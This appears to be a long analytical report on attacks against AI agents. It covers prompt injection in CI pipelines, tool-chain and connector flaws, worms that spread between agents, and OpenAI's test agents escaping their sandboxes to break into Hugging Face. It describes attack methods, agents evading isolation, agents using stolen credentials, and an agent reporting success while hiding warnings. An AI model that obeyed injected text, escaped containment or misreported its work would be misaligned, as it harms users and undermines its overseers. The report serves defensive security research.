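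The token very likely leaked through the flaw. The failed runs, the anonymous email and the later use of the token that Cline had missed are hard to explain otherwise. It is much less certain who took the token and whether the same person published the release.

Cline has since removed the bot, stopped using caches in any workflow that holds publishing credentials, and replaced long-lived npm tokens with short-lived proof of the workflow's identity. Removing the bot alone would not have been enough, because attackers can poison a cache without an AI agent. According to *The TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026), attackers did this in May 2026 to reach the release job of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and the packages they published carried valid proof of origin.

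### How common the pattern is

Researchers had already publicly described the weakness in Cline's bot. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) reported that build pipelines were giving AI agents text from strangers together with powerful tools and credentials. By default, Claude's GitHub component runs only for people who can change the project. Daelman called the setting that lifts this limit "extremely dangerous", and Cline used it. *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) covered the study on 4 December, 17 days before Cline added its bot.

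Daelman's employer, Aikido, sells security products and advertises its scanner in the same article, but the evidence that the flaw exists is good. Aikido tested the workflow that sorted issues for Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, in a private copy with test credentials. The agent wrote those credentials into the text of the issue, which anyone could have read on the real project. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Aikido offers weaker evidence of how common the flaw is. Daelman says it affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, but he doesn't say how many companies Aikido examined, so his count doesn't show what share were affected.

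*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides a better measure. It presents a program that reads workflow files without running them and traces where text from outsiders can go. The program looks for two patterns. In one, the text reaches the instructions of an agent that has tools, as happened at Cline. In the other, the text influences the model's answer, and a later script acts on that answer as if a maintainer had written it. The program then discards paths that an outsider cannot start, for instance because a maintainer must approve the run.

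The researchers ran the program on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed 496 of them as exploitable, or one for every 27 workflows. Of the confirmed flaws, 343 were previously unknown. This rate doesn't apply to GitHub projects in general, because the sample included only workflows that use AI components. It may also be too low for those workflows, because the researchers checked only the program's warnings and so could not count the flaws it missed.

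Their survey of 1,033 reusable components for AI-assisted work helps explain the number. Only 21 had a setting that controlled who could start them, and maintainers who use any of the others have to write that check themselves. Like Cline, other projects were slow to respond. Wang and colleagues reported 187 of the new flaws to maintainers and had received 26 replies at the time of writing.

Other teams found related flaws in AI developers' products in 2026. Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University got GitHub agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to reveal credentials, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. Levi's *GitLost* describes how an issue in a public repository led GitHub's agent to disclose data from private repositories in the same organisation.

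Elad Meged of Novee Security tested the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets, and after each fix he found another way to extract them. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he describes a harness that approves a command because it looks safe and then publishes the output because that is the default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," he says. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee counted similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, but gives no rate.

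None of these figures measures how often such a flaw leads to a malicious release. Wang and colleagues took their main example from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where an agent suggests labels for new issues and a script applies them, so the obvious risk is a wrong label. Worty and Madder reported in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (November 2026) that they had started from a prompt injection in this workflow, escaped the agent's sandbox and used a poisoned cache to gain control of what OpenAI could publish as the Codex npm package. Developers download that package millions of times a month. Worty and Madder work for Depi, which sells supply-chain security, and they published with OpenAI's permission. Wang and colleagues had excluded sandbox escapes and cache poisoning from their study, so their program could find the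 entry point into OpenAI's pipeline but not how far an attacker could get from there.

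## Flaws between the model and its tools

Cline gave its agent a general command shell, so anyone who could mislead the agent could run commands. Narrower tools can limit what a misled agent can do, but a narrow tool that handles the model's input carelessly can still do far more than its description suggests. In 2026 Microsoft's researchers found two flaws of this kind in Semantic Kernel, the company's open-source framework for building agents. One let an attacker run code through a hotel search, and the other through a file transfer.

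### How the model's words become a tool's input

When a developer registers a function as a tool, Semantic Kernel gives the model the function's name, a description and a list of its parameters, which are the values the function needs to run. The model then names a tool and fills in its parameters, so if a user asks for hotels in Paris, it names the hotel search and gives "Paris" as the city. Semantic Kernel reads these values from the model's text and passes them to the function, which runs as ordinary code on the host, the machine where the agent runs.

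The model chooses the city in the hotel search, possibly while following a stranger's text, but the developer who writes the search may think of the city as a value from their own application. Microsoft's *When Prompts Become Shells* (2026) advises developers to treat any parameter the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. The researchers demonstrated both flaws on agents built with Semantic Kernel and published the details in May, after Microsoft had fixed them. They don't report how often the model obeyed the attacker's instructions.

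### A hotel search that ran code

The researchers' hotel agent kept its data in the In-Memory Vector Store, a Semantic Kernel component that holds records in working memory and finds them by similarity of meaning. The search first filtered the records by city. To do this, it inserted the city's name into a line of Python code and ran that line, so any code in the city's name could run too. SQL injection exploits the same mistake. A full fix was possible because the search function is ordinary software.

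The framework's developers had foreseen the danger and added a checker that accepted only one kind of expression and rejected any that contained a name on a forbidden list. The framework then ran the expression without Python's built-in functions. The researchers reached the operating system through names missing from the list. With a single prompt, they got the agent to open the calculator on the host, a common and harmless way to show that an attacker could start other programs too. The repaired checker relies mainly on lists of what a filter may contain and rejects everything else.

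To exploit this flaw, CVE-2026-26030, an attacker had to be able to influence what the agent read. The agent also had to use the framework's search plugin with the In-Memory Vector Store in its default configuration. The flaw affects versions of the Python package before 1.39.4. GitLab reproduces an advisory that also recommends avoiding this store in production.

MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), an entry in the public register of security flaws, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The score measures the possible harm to an agent that meets the conditions. Microsoft doesn't estimate how many agents met them.

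### A way around the sandbox

Semantic Kernel also has a plugin that lets agents run Python code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. Helper functions on the host move files in and out of the sandbox. In the version for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, a developer had accidentally marked the download helper as a tool. The model could therefore call the helper, which let it save a file anywhere on the host. A misled agent could create a malicious script in the sandbox, where it couldn't harm the host, and then save it in a host folder whose programs Windows starts when a user signs in.

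The sandbox itself worked, but the agent copied the file out with a function built for that purpose. A tester who tried only to escape from inside the sandbox would have found nothing wrong. In both the .NET and Python versions, the upload helper accepted any file on the host, so a misled agent could also copy passwords or keys into the sandbox.

Microsoft removed the mark that made the download helper a tool, and added a check that limits the helper to approved folders when a developer's own code calls it. Developers have to switch on the similar protection for uploads. This second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, affects .NET versions before 1.71.0. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592* also lists the Python package before 1.39.3, which fits the upload problem. Developers who could not upgrade immediately could add their own check on file locations, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026).

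MITRE's record includes a US government assessment from 9 February 2026 that noted no exploitation, but that was three months before Microsoft published its detailed account. Microsoft warns that upgrading does not show whether someone had already used either flaw. It advises companies that find signs of an intrusion to replace the credentials the agent could reach and investigate which other systems the host could contact. The demonstrations stopped at the host, but an attacker who controlled it could have continued from there.

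Both flaws are familiar types. MITRE classes the first as code injection, and NIST's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) classes the second as path traversal, in which a program fails to keep a file location within permitted folders. Microsoft argues that the model was not at fault, because it turned language into tool calls as designed. This is a good reason to repair the tools, since the repairs work whichever model the agent uses. But Microsoft's argument understates the model's role, because an outsider could reach these functions only if the model passed on a stranger's instructions.

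AutoGen Studio, an open-source interface for prototyping agents, has the same problem as Semantic Kernel. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a chain of flaws in it that starts with untrusted web content.

### A read-only connector that could write

Anthropic's PostgreSQL connector, a reference example for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), had a related flaw. MCP is a standard way to offer tools to agents, and the connector was supposed to let them read a PostgreSQL database without changing it. It ran each query in a read-only transaction, in which the database refuses changes. But a query could contain several commands, and one could end the read-only transaction before the next made a change. A tester who tried a single forbidden command would have seen the database refuse it and might have concluded that the protection worked.

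Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) traces the flaw to the first release, in November 2024. A researcher reported it eight days later, and Datadog reported it independently in April 2025 and supplied a fix. Anthropic corrected the source code and archived the project on 29 May, but the downloadable packages still had the flaw. In August, developers were still downloading the npm package about 21,000 times a week and a ready-to-run copy on the software site Docker Hub about 1,000 times.

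TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* shows how an agent could expose this flaw to outsiders. Researchers at TrendAI, which belongs to the security vendor Trend Micro, ran the demonstration in a simulated company. An AI agent read customers' support tickets from a database and answered them in comments that the customers could see. The same database held tokens for logging in to the company's systems. Customers could not read the tokens, but the agent's account had access to them.

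The researchers submitted a ticket worded like an internal procedure. The agent followed it and made two tool calls, one to read all the tokens and another to write them into the ticket's comments. The second call used the flaw in the connector. The attacker could then collect the tokens by opening the ticket. The agent had used its own account and an approved tool throughout, so the database's access controls did not stop it.

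This is largely the confused deputy problem, though Park presents it as a new class of attack, "return-to-tool", in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*. The more useful observation in the series is that an agent can make an old flaw reachable. An ordinary support application sends only the database queries that its developers wrote, so a customer could not have sent the harmful one. With the agent in between, a customer could cause that query to be sent by submitting a ticket.

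TrendAI doesn't name the model behind the support agent in this demonstration or report how many attempts it made. It also doesn't explain how the agent posted its normal replies, which a working read-only connector would have blocked. If the agent had another way to post comments, the attacker could have used that and would not have needed the flaw.

TrendAI also exaggerates the exposure. Park infers "countless production deployments" from more than 100,000 downloads of the Docker copy, but download counts are a poor guide to actual use, as they were for Cline. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* states that the flaw had been public for over a year when Docker removed the copy. The first private report was that old, but Datadog didn't publish the flaw until August 2025, and Docker confirmed TrendAI's report and planned the removal in January 2026.

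The best defence in this case would have been to deny the support agent's account access to the table of tokens, which, as TrendAI points out, the agent has no reason to read. This would have worked even if the connector failed and the agent had another way to post comments. A read-only setting is less dependable. Willison (2025) noted, about a different database connector, that such a setting removes one way of sending data to an attacker, which is to write it into the database. The setting no longer provides this protection if the agent can switch it off with a query.

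Other connectors have had the same weakness. AWS's September bulletin *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes how to bypass the read-only check in Amazon's own PostgreSQL connector before version 1.1.7. The consequences could be worse in this case, because an attacker might run operating system commands on a customer-managed database server. In another bulletin on the connector, AWS (2026) recommends giving it a database account with only the privileges it needs, so that the database enforces the limit regardless of the query.

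### How ChainFuzzer searches for chains of tools

These demonstrations can't show how common such paths are. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, March 2026) searched for them systematically in 20 open-source agent applications, using a fuzzer, a program that feeds software many varied inputs and watches for harmful results.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it to a file and runs the file. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they let whoever wrote the download run code on the agent's machine.

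ChainFuzzer starts from the last tool in such a chain. It searches every tool's source code for functions that run commands or code, request web addresses, query databases or fill in page templates. It keeps a tool only if the tool's inputs can affect what the dangerous function does, which excludes tools that always run the same command. Of the 998 tools in the 20 applications, 199 met this test.

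The program then works backwards to find tools that could supply those inputs. It links two tools directly if the output of one fits the input of the other, as when a search returns an address that a download tool can use. It links them indirectly if one tool can save something in a file or database that the other can later read or run. Many of these links are possible but pointless, so a language model discards chains that no realistic task would need. This left 2,388 candidate chains. The researchers checked 200 by hand and found that every link was correct in 183 of them, but they did not estimate how many real chains the program had missed.

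Next, ChainFuzzer uses a language model to write a request that should lead the agent through the chain of tools in order. It runs the agent with this request and compares the agent's tool calls with the intended chain. If the agent skipped a step or looked for a file that did not exist, ChainFuzzer revises that part of the request and tries again. It accepts a request only after five successful runs in a row, and it found acceptable requests for 2,213 chains. On the 200 sampled chains, the first drafts led the agent through the whole chain in 27.05 per cent of runs, and the revised requests did so in 95.45 per cent.

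Finally, ChainFuzzer inserts a harmful value into the user's message or into outside material that a tool reads, and monitors the dangerous function. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which often refused. When it did, ChainFuzzer changed the form of the value and tried again. In a test on 100 flaws, the original values worked in 18.2 per cent of trials and the altered ones in 88.6 per cent. The second figure is high partly because ChainFuzzer had already triggered all 100 flaws. Still, a tester who tried only the obvious values would mostly have seen refusals, and might have thought the tools were safe when only the model was blocking the attack.

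### What the 83 per cent measures

ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 (82.74 per cent) needed more than one tool, and the other 63 needed one. The whole search took 68 hours, and the program took about 19 minutes on average to find its first vulnerability in an application.

| Harmful effect | Through the user's message | Through outside material | Total |
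|---|---|---|---|
| Running system commands | 82 | 39 | 121 |
| Running program code | 53 | 26 | 79 |
| Sending requests to internal addresses | 44 | 53 | 97 |
| Altering database queries | 29 | 16 | 45 |
| Injecting code into page templates | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| All | 225 | 140 | 365 |

Because 302 of the 365 vulnerabilities needed several tools, Wu and colleagues conclude that testing one tool at a time would miss most of them. In a separate test, they ran ChainFuzzer without the part that finds chains. It confirmed 63 vulnerabilities, the same as the number of single-tool vulnerabilities the full program had found, and these covered only three of the five kinds of harmful effect. This is a weak baseline because a program that can't look for chains will miss vulnerabilities that need them. The researchers cite earlier programs that test single calls but didn't run any of them on the 20 applications,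 so it is unknown how many of the 365 those programs would find.

The choice of applications also affects the share. The researchers selected agent projects on GitHub that had at least 2,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and supported work with several tools. The applications averaged about 50 tools, which allows many combinations, so a company whose agent has three tools should not expect the same 83 per cent. The sample also includes general frameworks such as LangChain, where the developer who builds the final agent decides which tools and permissions it gets.

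The paper defines a vulnerability broadly. For system commands, which make up a third of the total, the harmful value only had to influence the input of the function that runs them. For program code, database queries and templates, the researchers also required a visible test effect. Some agents are meant to run commands for their users, so a command that reaches this function may be intended behavior. The individual findings are hard to check because the paper reports no responses from the applications' developers and has a placeholder where the address of its published materials should be.

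The threat also depends on who the attacker is. In 225 cases the harmful value came from the user, which is a real threat when the agent runs on another company's server but much less of one when people run it on their own computers. The 140 cases that began with outside material are closer to the attacks on Copilot and Cline, but even in those cases ChainFuzzer had written the user's request so that the agent would follow the chain. An attacker who controls only a web page has to wait for someone to make a suitable request, and the researchers did not measure how often ordinary requests make the agent follow these chains. They also don't report how many of the 140 cases needed several tools.

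Testing each tool separately could still have revealed a good deal, since ChainFuzzer found the 199 dangerous tools by examining their code one at a time. That step could not establish whether an attacker's text could reach them through the agent's other tools. Each of the 365 vulnerabilities ends in one of the 199 tools, so many must share a final tool. The 302 multi-tool vulnerabilities are therefore better understood as paths to dangerous tools than as separate defects.

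This makes repairs easier than one would expect from the total. Wu and colleagues recommend limiting what dangerous tools accept, for example by allowing only fixed commands with checked values, or only approved web addresses. They also suggest recording where data came from, so that a tool can refuse to run text from a web page as a command. They did not test these defences, but a strict limit on a final tool should block every chain that depends on the same unsafe input, including chains ChainFuzzer did not find.

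## Attacks that spread from one agent to another

ChainFuzzer followed harmful text from tool to tool inside a single agent. When agents exchange messages, an attack can also spread to another agent with its own tools, credentials and owner. Sometimes an agent passes on a false report that leads another agent to do something harmful. In a worm, each agent that receives the attack text passes it on. The evidence comes mostly from controlled experiments, plus one two-week trial in which researchers attacked agents running in a live laboratory.

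### Morris II and Prompt Infection

Worms made of ordinary text date from 2024, when Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented Morris II. They aimed it at AI email assistants that search old mail before drafting a message. An assistant stored the malicious email, found it in a later search and copied it into a new email, along with private details from the user's other mail. The recipient's assistant could then do the same.

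*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test of a worm that spreads between AI email assistants. The test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The worm could spread only through assistants that stored, retrieved and processed mail automatically. The experiment showed that such a worm could work, but not that one had spread through public email.

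Later in 2024, Lee and Tiwari, in *Prompt Infection*, got malicious text to copy itself among agents working together on a task, even when the agents did not share all their messages. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, reported that this attack succeeded over 80 per cent of the time with GPT-4o. Lee and Tiwari proposed labelling text that comes from an agent, and reported that labels slowed the spread considerably when combined with existing safeguards. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes a later demonstration, AgentHopper, which spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories.

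### One agent's report becomes another's instruction

Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task into steps and assigns each one to another agent. The orchestrator depends on the other agents' reports. If an agent reports an error, for example, the orchestrator looks for another way to finish the task.

In a controlled experiment, Triedman and colleagues prepared web pages and files whose text imitated an error report. When an agent opened one and returned its text, the orchestrator treated the text as a report from one of its own agents. The orchestrator then directed the agent that runs code to execute a malicious program.

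No attacker controlled any of the agents, so the orchestrator had some reason to trust them. But an agent that has just read a stranger's page may repeat the stranger's words in its own report. Triedman and colleagues call such an agent a confused deputy, after Hardy. The orchestrator also had no reliable way to tell which parts of the report came from outside, which is an example of the lost context that *CONTINUITY* describes.

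The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, and kept their default settings as far as possible. They ran AutoGen with three orchestrators, each with four agents that read files, browsed the web, wrote code and ran code. An attempt counted as a success if the system reached the point of executing the malicious program. For safety, the researchers had changed the code-running agent to write a marker to a file instead.

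The table compares the attack through a web page with a direct request for the same kind of harmful action. Each combination of model and orchestrator had 60 runs of the web attack, covering two wordings of the user's request and three false error messages. Gemini models did not work with Crew AI.

| Model | Direct request refused | Direct request carried out | Web attack, AutoGen | Web attack, Crew AI | Web attack, MetaGPT |
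|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 0% | 58–73% | 62% | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 6% | 88–100% | 43% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 37% | 73–88% | not tested | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 41% | 33–60% | not tested | 2% |

The paper's headline range for the web attack's success rate, averaged across models, is 45 to 64 per cent. This range seems to be mistaken, because the averages printed for AutoGen's web attack match the means of its rates for local files, and vice versa. Going by the rates for individual models, the web attack on AutoGen succeeded in 67 to 77 per cent of runs, depending on the orchestrator.

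Three older prompt injections, which addressed the model directly instead of imitating a report, succeeded 0 or 1 per cent of the time wherever the researchers tested them. As with MemGhost, tests that used only known injections would have made the systems look safer than they were.

In other logged runs, one agent objected but the group did the harmful thing anyway. In a run on AutoGen, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote a malicious script of its own, with a comment saying not to execute it, and the code-running agent executed it. A tester who examined only the coding agent would have recorded a pass. In several runs on Crew AI, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator never received the warnings and ordered the coding agent to run the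 program.

These logs show that a group can do what one of its members refuses to do, but Triedman and colleagues don't say how often this happened. That rate can't be worked out from the table, which compares two ways of asking the same group, because even the direct requests went to whole multi-agent systems rather than single agents. The difference is large for the OpenAI models and much smaller for the Gemini models, which carried out about four in ten direct requests. All four models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones. A better model would not remove the orchestrator's reliance on reports, which is part of the system's design.

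### A worm among OpenClaw agents

In these attacks the harm stayed within one user's system. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm that spreads between agents with different owners. The paper first appeared in March 2026 as *ClawWorm*. The worm targeted OpenClaw, the personal agent used in the MemGhost experiment. OpenClaw can join group chats and install "skills", which are packages of instructions from a public marketplace.

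The worm worked much like MemGhost's false notes, but its text went into the file that holds the agent's operating instructions. The text reached the agent through a web link, a skill or a direct message from an infected agent. If the agent saved the text, it had new standing instructions to run a command and send the worm to others.

Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination of five models, three routes and three harmful commands. A trial counted as a full success if the target agent saved the text, ran the command after a restart and then included the worm in its reply to an ordinary message in a new chat. An infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target.

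| Model | Saved the text | Ran the command | Passed it on | All three | All three, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% | 22% |

The overall rate was 63 per cent. Skills were the most successful route, at 82 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for direct messages and 51 per cent for web links. However, the paper lists "pre-installed skill packages" among the parts the researchers set up in advance. The figure for skills may therefore not account for agents that would have refused to install the package.

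With Kimi-K2.5, agents passed the worm on more often than they ran its command. The model sometimes blocked the command but still sent the text to others. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". An owner who looked only for harmful commands would miss them.

In these trials, "passed it on" meant that the agent sent the worm, whether or not another agent caught it. The researchers measured onward infection separately in 90 chains of up to five hops, in which each newly infected agent had to infect the next. Chains averaged 4.8 hops with skills, 4.1 with web links, and 3.0 with direct messages. Skills and links deliver the same text every time, but with direct messages each model had to write the text out again, and it became vaguer and less commanding along the way. The paper doesn't specify a model for the chains, so they presumably ran on its default, MiniMax-M2.5,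 which was also the easiest to infect.

### When an outbreak grows

Whether a worm keeps spreading depends on how many new agents each infected agent infects. Suppose each infected agent contacts five others and each contact succeeds with probability 0.3. Each agent then infects 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 others on average. Starting from one infected agent, the expected number of new infections is 1.5 in the first round, 2.25 in the second and about 3.4 in the third, so the outbreak grows.

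If an infected agent contacts five others and infects each with probability 0.1, it infects 0.5 others on average. The expected number of new infections falls from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 in successive steps, and the outbreak dies out after reaching about one further agent in total. With five contacts, the expected number grows from step to step only if the probability is above 0.2.

The average doesn't show the effect of chance, which matters most at the start. Even at 0.3, the first agent infects no others in 17 per cent of cases (0.7⁵), and about a third of outbreaks die out by chance.

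Repeated contact can allow a worm to spread when it would otherwise die out. Three independent attempts, each with a 0.1 probability of success, have a combined probability of 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27, which raises the average number of new infections per infected agent from 0.5 to 1.4. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because an agent that refuses once is more likely to refuse again. Kimi-K2.5's full-success rate rose from 22 per cent on the first attempt to 40 per cent after up to three, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to 53 per cent.

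A worm's spread also depends on how unevenly contacts are distributed. Out of every ten agents, nine might have one contact each and the tenth might have 41, which still averages five. If the probability of infecting each contact is 0.1, each of the nine would infect 0.1 agents on average, but the tenth would infect about four. A worm that seems bound to die out, judging by the average number of contacts, can therefore spread widely once it reaches an agent in a busy group chat.

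When each contact has a 0.3 chance of passing on the worm, an infected agent with five contacts infects 1.5 others on average. If owners reset it after two contacts, the average falls to 0.6. But a reset agent can catch the worm again unless its owner also fixes the weakness.

Zhang and colleagues used their own rates in a model of 40,000 agents, in which each agent had five contacts per cycle and owners reset some of the infected agents. When owners reset 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle, the share of agents infected settled at 95 to 97 per cent, depending on the language model. When owners reset half of them, it settled at 37 to 58 per cent. The worm died out when owners reset half of the infected agents and each agent had only one contact per cycle.

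These figures are projections. They assume that every agent has five contacts, so there are no hubs. They also use the rate at which agents completed all three steps, although an agent can spread the worm without running the command. For Kimi-K2.5, counting every agent that passed the text on would raise the average number of new infections from 2.0 to 2.75.

### Six agents in a live laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller but more natural network of six OpenClaw agents, which they ran for two weeks. Each agent had its own virtual machine, memory, email account and command shell. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on Discord, a group-chat service. The other two used Claude Opus 4.6 on a second server. Twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. The study was not designed to estimate failure rates.

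The case closest to a worm began when a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document. The researcher later added harmful rules, and Ash followed them when reminded to check the document. Ash removed people from the server and sent another agent, Flux, an email meant to make Flux shut down. Ash also shared the link with a third agent, Jarvis, without any instruction to do so from the researcher or in the document.

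Shapira and colleagues write that this extended the attacker's control to a second agent. Their claim goes slightly beyond the case they describe, because they report no harmful action by Jarvis. Ash did everything the *AgentWorm* trials required of an infected agent, but the case does not establish that a second agent became infected.

False information spread more easily. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and told Ash that a named person was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to everyone on its contact list, and within minutes several participants asked about it. Ash also tried to publish the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but an unrelated suspension prevented it. In another case, a researcher told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, at their owners'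 expense.

Some attempts failed. One researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system notice with hidden instructions for any agent that read it. The agent decoded the instructions and refused to publish them, and refused again when the researcher put similar instructions in an image. In another case, a researcher asked both Claude-based agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, and only Mira complied. When the two agents later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira adopted Doug's more cautious policy.

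The same channel can therefore carry warnings as well as attacks. But agreement between agents is weak evidence that they are right. When a researcher emailed Doug and Mira that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account, both agents checked by asking that account. They reached the correct answer and congratulated each other, but an impostor would have given them the same reply. Agents can also pass things to each other without an attacker. OpenAI's test agents built a message board, and agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests reused accounts left by earlier agents.

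### Laboratory networks and deployed ones

These experiments may exaggerate the danger because agents in a laboratory may trust messages more than deployed agents do. The *AgentWorm* network gives some support to this concern. Its agents all ran on one computer, and a relay simulated the chat services between them. There was no other traffic to distract the agents and no person to notice an odd request. Zhang and colleagues accept that a real worm would spread more slowly and succeed less often per hop. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a study of worms that cross between agent platforms, also used controlled environments.

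*Agents of Chaos* supports the objection in another way. People prompted most of what its agents did, so a worm that needs agents to send messages without prompting would have spread slowly among them.

The choice of framework also matters. Zhang and colleagues tested their worm on Hermes, an agent framework that scans skills before installing them. The scanner blocked the original worm every time. A version rewritten to get past the scanner succeeded in 57 per cent of 60 trials, compared with 91 per cent for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

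Evidence from deployed OpenClaw agents suggests that many are no better protected than the laboratory ones. In April 2026 Zhang and colleagues collected OpenClaw configuration files that people had published on GitHub. These included 14 from active deployments and 36 backups of configurations that someone had used. None of the 50 switched on the sandbox or restricted which commands the agent could run. Of the backups, 29 required a login to reach the agent, but a login doesn't stop a worm that arrives through a chat the agent has already joined. The sample is small, and people who publish their configurations may be less careful than others, but the settings that left the laboratory agents exposed were OpenClaw's defaults.

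The missing sandbox matters because it was the only built-in control that stopped the worm. With the sandbox on, changes to the instruction file disappeared at the end of the session, and no trial succeeded. Restricting which commands agents could run blocked the harmful ones, but agents still saved the worm in 75 per cent of trials and passed it on in 70 per cent. Written warnings in the agent's instructions reduced the rate of full success from 65 per cent to 37 per cent at best. The sandbox also discards useful changes to an agent's instructions, which is presumably a drawback.

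Deployed agents also encounter unfamiliar agents. Moltbook registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues, though some may not have been active. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a Trend Micro report on malicious OpenClaw skills that distributed Atomic, a program that steals data from Macs. This was ordinary malware delivered through a marketplace, not a worm that agents pass on, but it shows that attackers already use one of the three routes.

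By the spread calculation, deployed agents would have to be cautious enough to keep the success rate below 20 per cent, assuming five contacts and no clean-up. That is half the rate for the most resistant model in the *AgentWorm* trials. Reductions of that size may be possible. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 attack routes on a six-agent system that it describes as representative of real products, and four defences together cut the success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. If those were rates per contact, five contacts would produce 1.6 new infections without the defences and 0.2 with them. But the rates are for injections within one fixed system, so they can't be used to estimate how a worm would spread between agents with different owners.

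The number of contacts an agent has matters as much as the success rate, and it varies with how people use their agents. An assistant that exchanges messages only with its owner cannot pass a worm to anyone else's agent, but one that posts in large group chats could pass one to many.

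## OpenAI's test agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI meant to keep its test agents isolated from one another and from the internet, with each agent working on its own task in its own sandbox. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, many of them exchanged messages through a shared server, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

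The fullest account of the incident is the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the main findings, but OpenAI was describing its own failure. Hugging Face published its first account before it knew whose agents were responsible. The two accounts largely agree where they overlap.

### A hacking test and a package proxy

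ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in software. A working exploit gives the agent a secret string of text called a flag, which it submits as its answer. OpenAI runs such tests before it releases a model, to decide what safeguards the model needs.

To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests or outputs. The agents also ran without the standing instructions OpenAI gives its models in products, and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, OpenAI prompted the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths".

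Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running on Sol, with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

With the classifiers off, only the sandboxes and the network around them could contain the agents. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection and got software packages through a proxy, JFrog's Artifactory. Many sandboxes logged in to the proxy with the same credential.

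This arrangement created two connections that OpenAI had not planned. The proxy could contact the internet, so an agent that could control the proxy's requests could reach the internet too. Agents in different sandboxes could also leave files for each other on a server they shared. A tester might have found the first connection by examining one sandbox, but would have needed at least two sandboxes to find the second.

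### Notes between agents in May and June

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task with links to files on Google Drive that it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to make the proxy fetch the files and failed, but in the process it wrote a file to the proxy. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file. It left a note on the proxy asking any agent that found the file to upload it.

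Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, and the proxy became a message board. The shared credential already let them read and write files, so they did not need to exploit a flaw to do this. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the proxy to make it fetch internet pages for them, partly by following advice on the board.

On the same day, agents with limited web access, working on an unrelated task, found six Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. The agents used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. Still, its agents had built a message board, reached the internet through the proxy and used other people's credentials on Hugging Face six weeks before the break-in.

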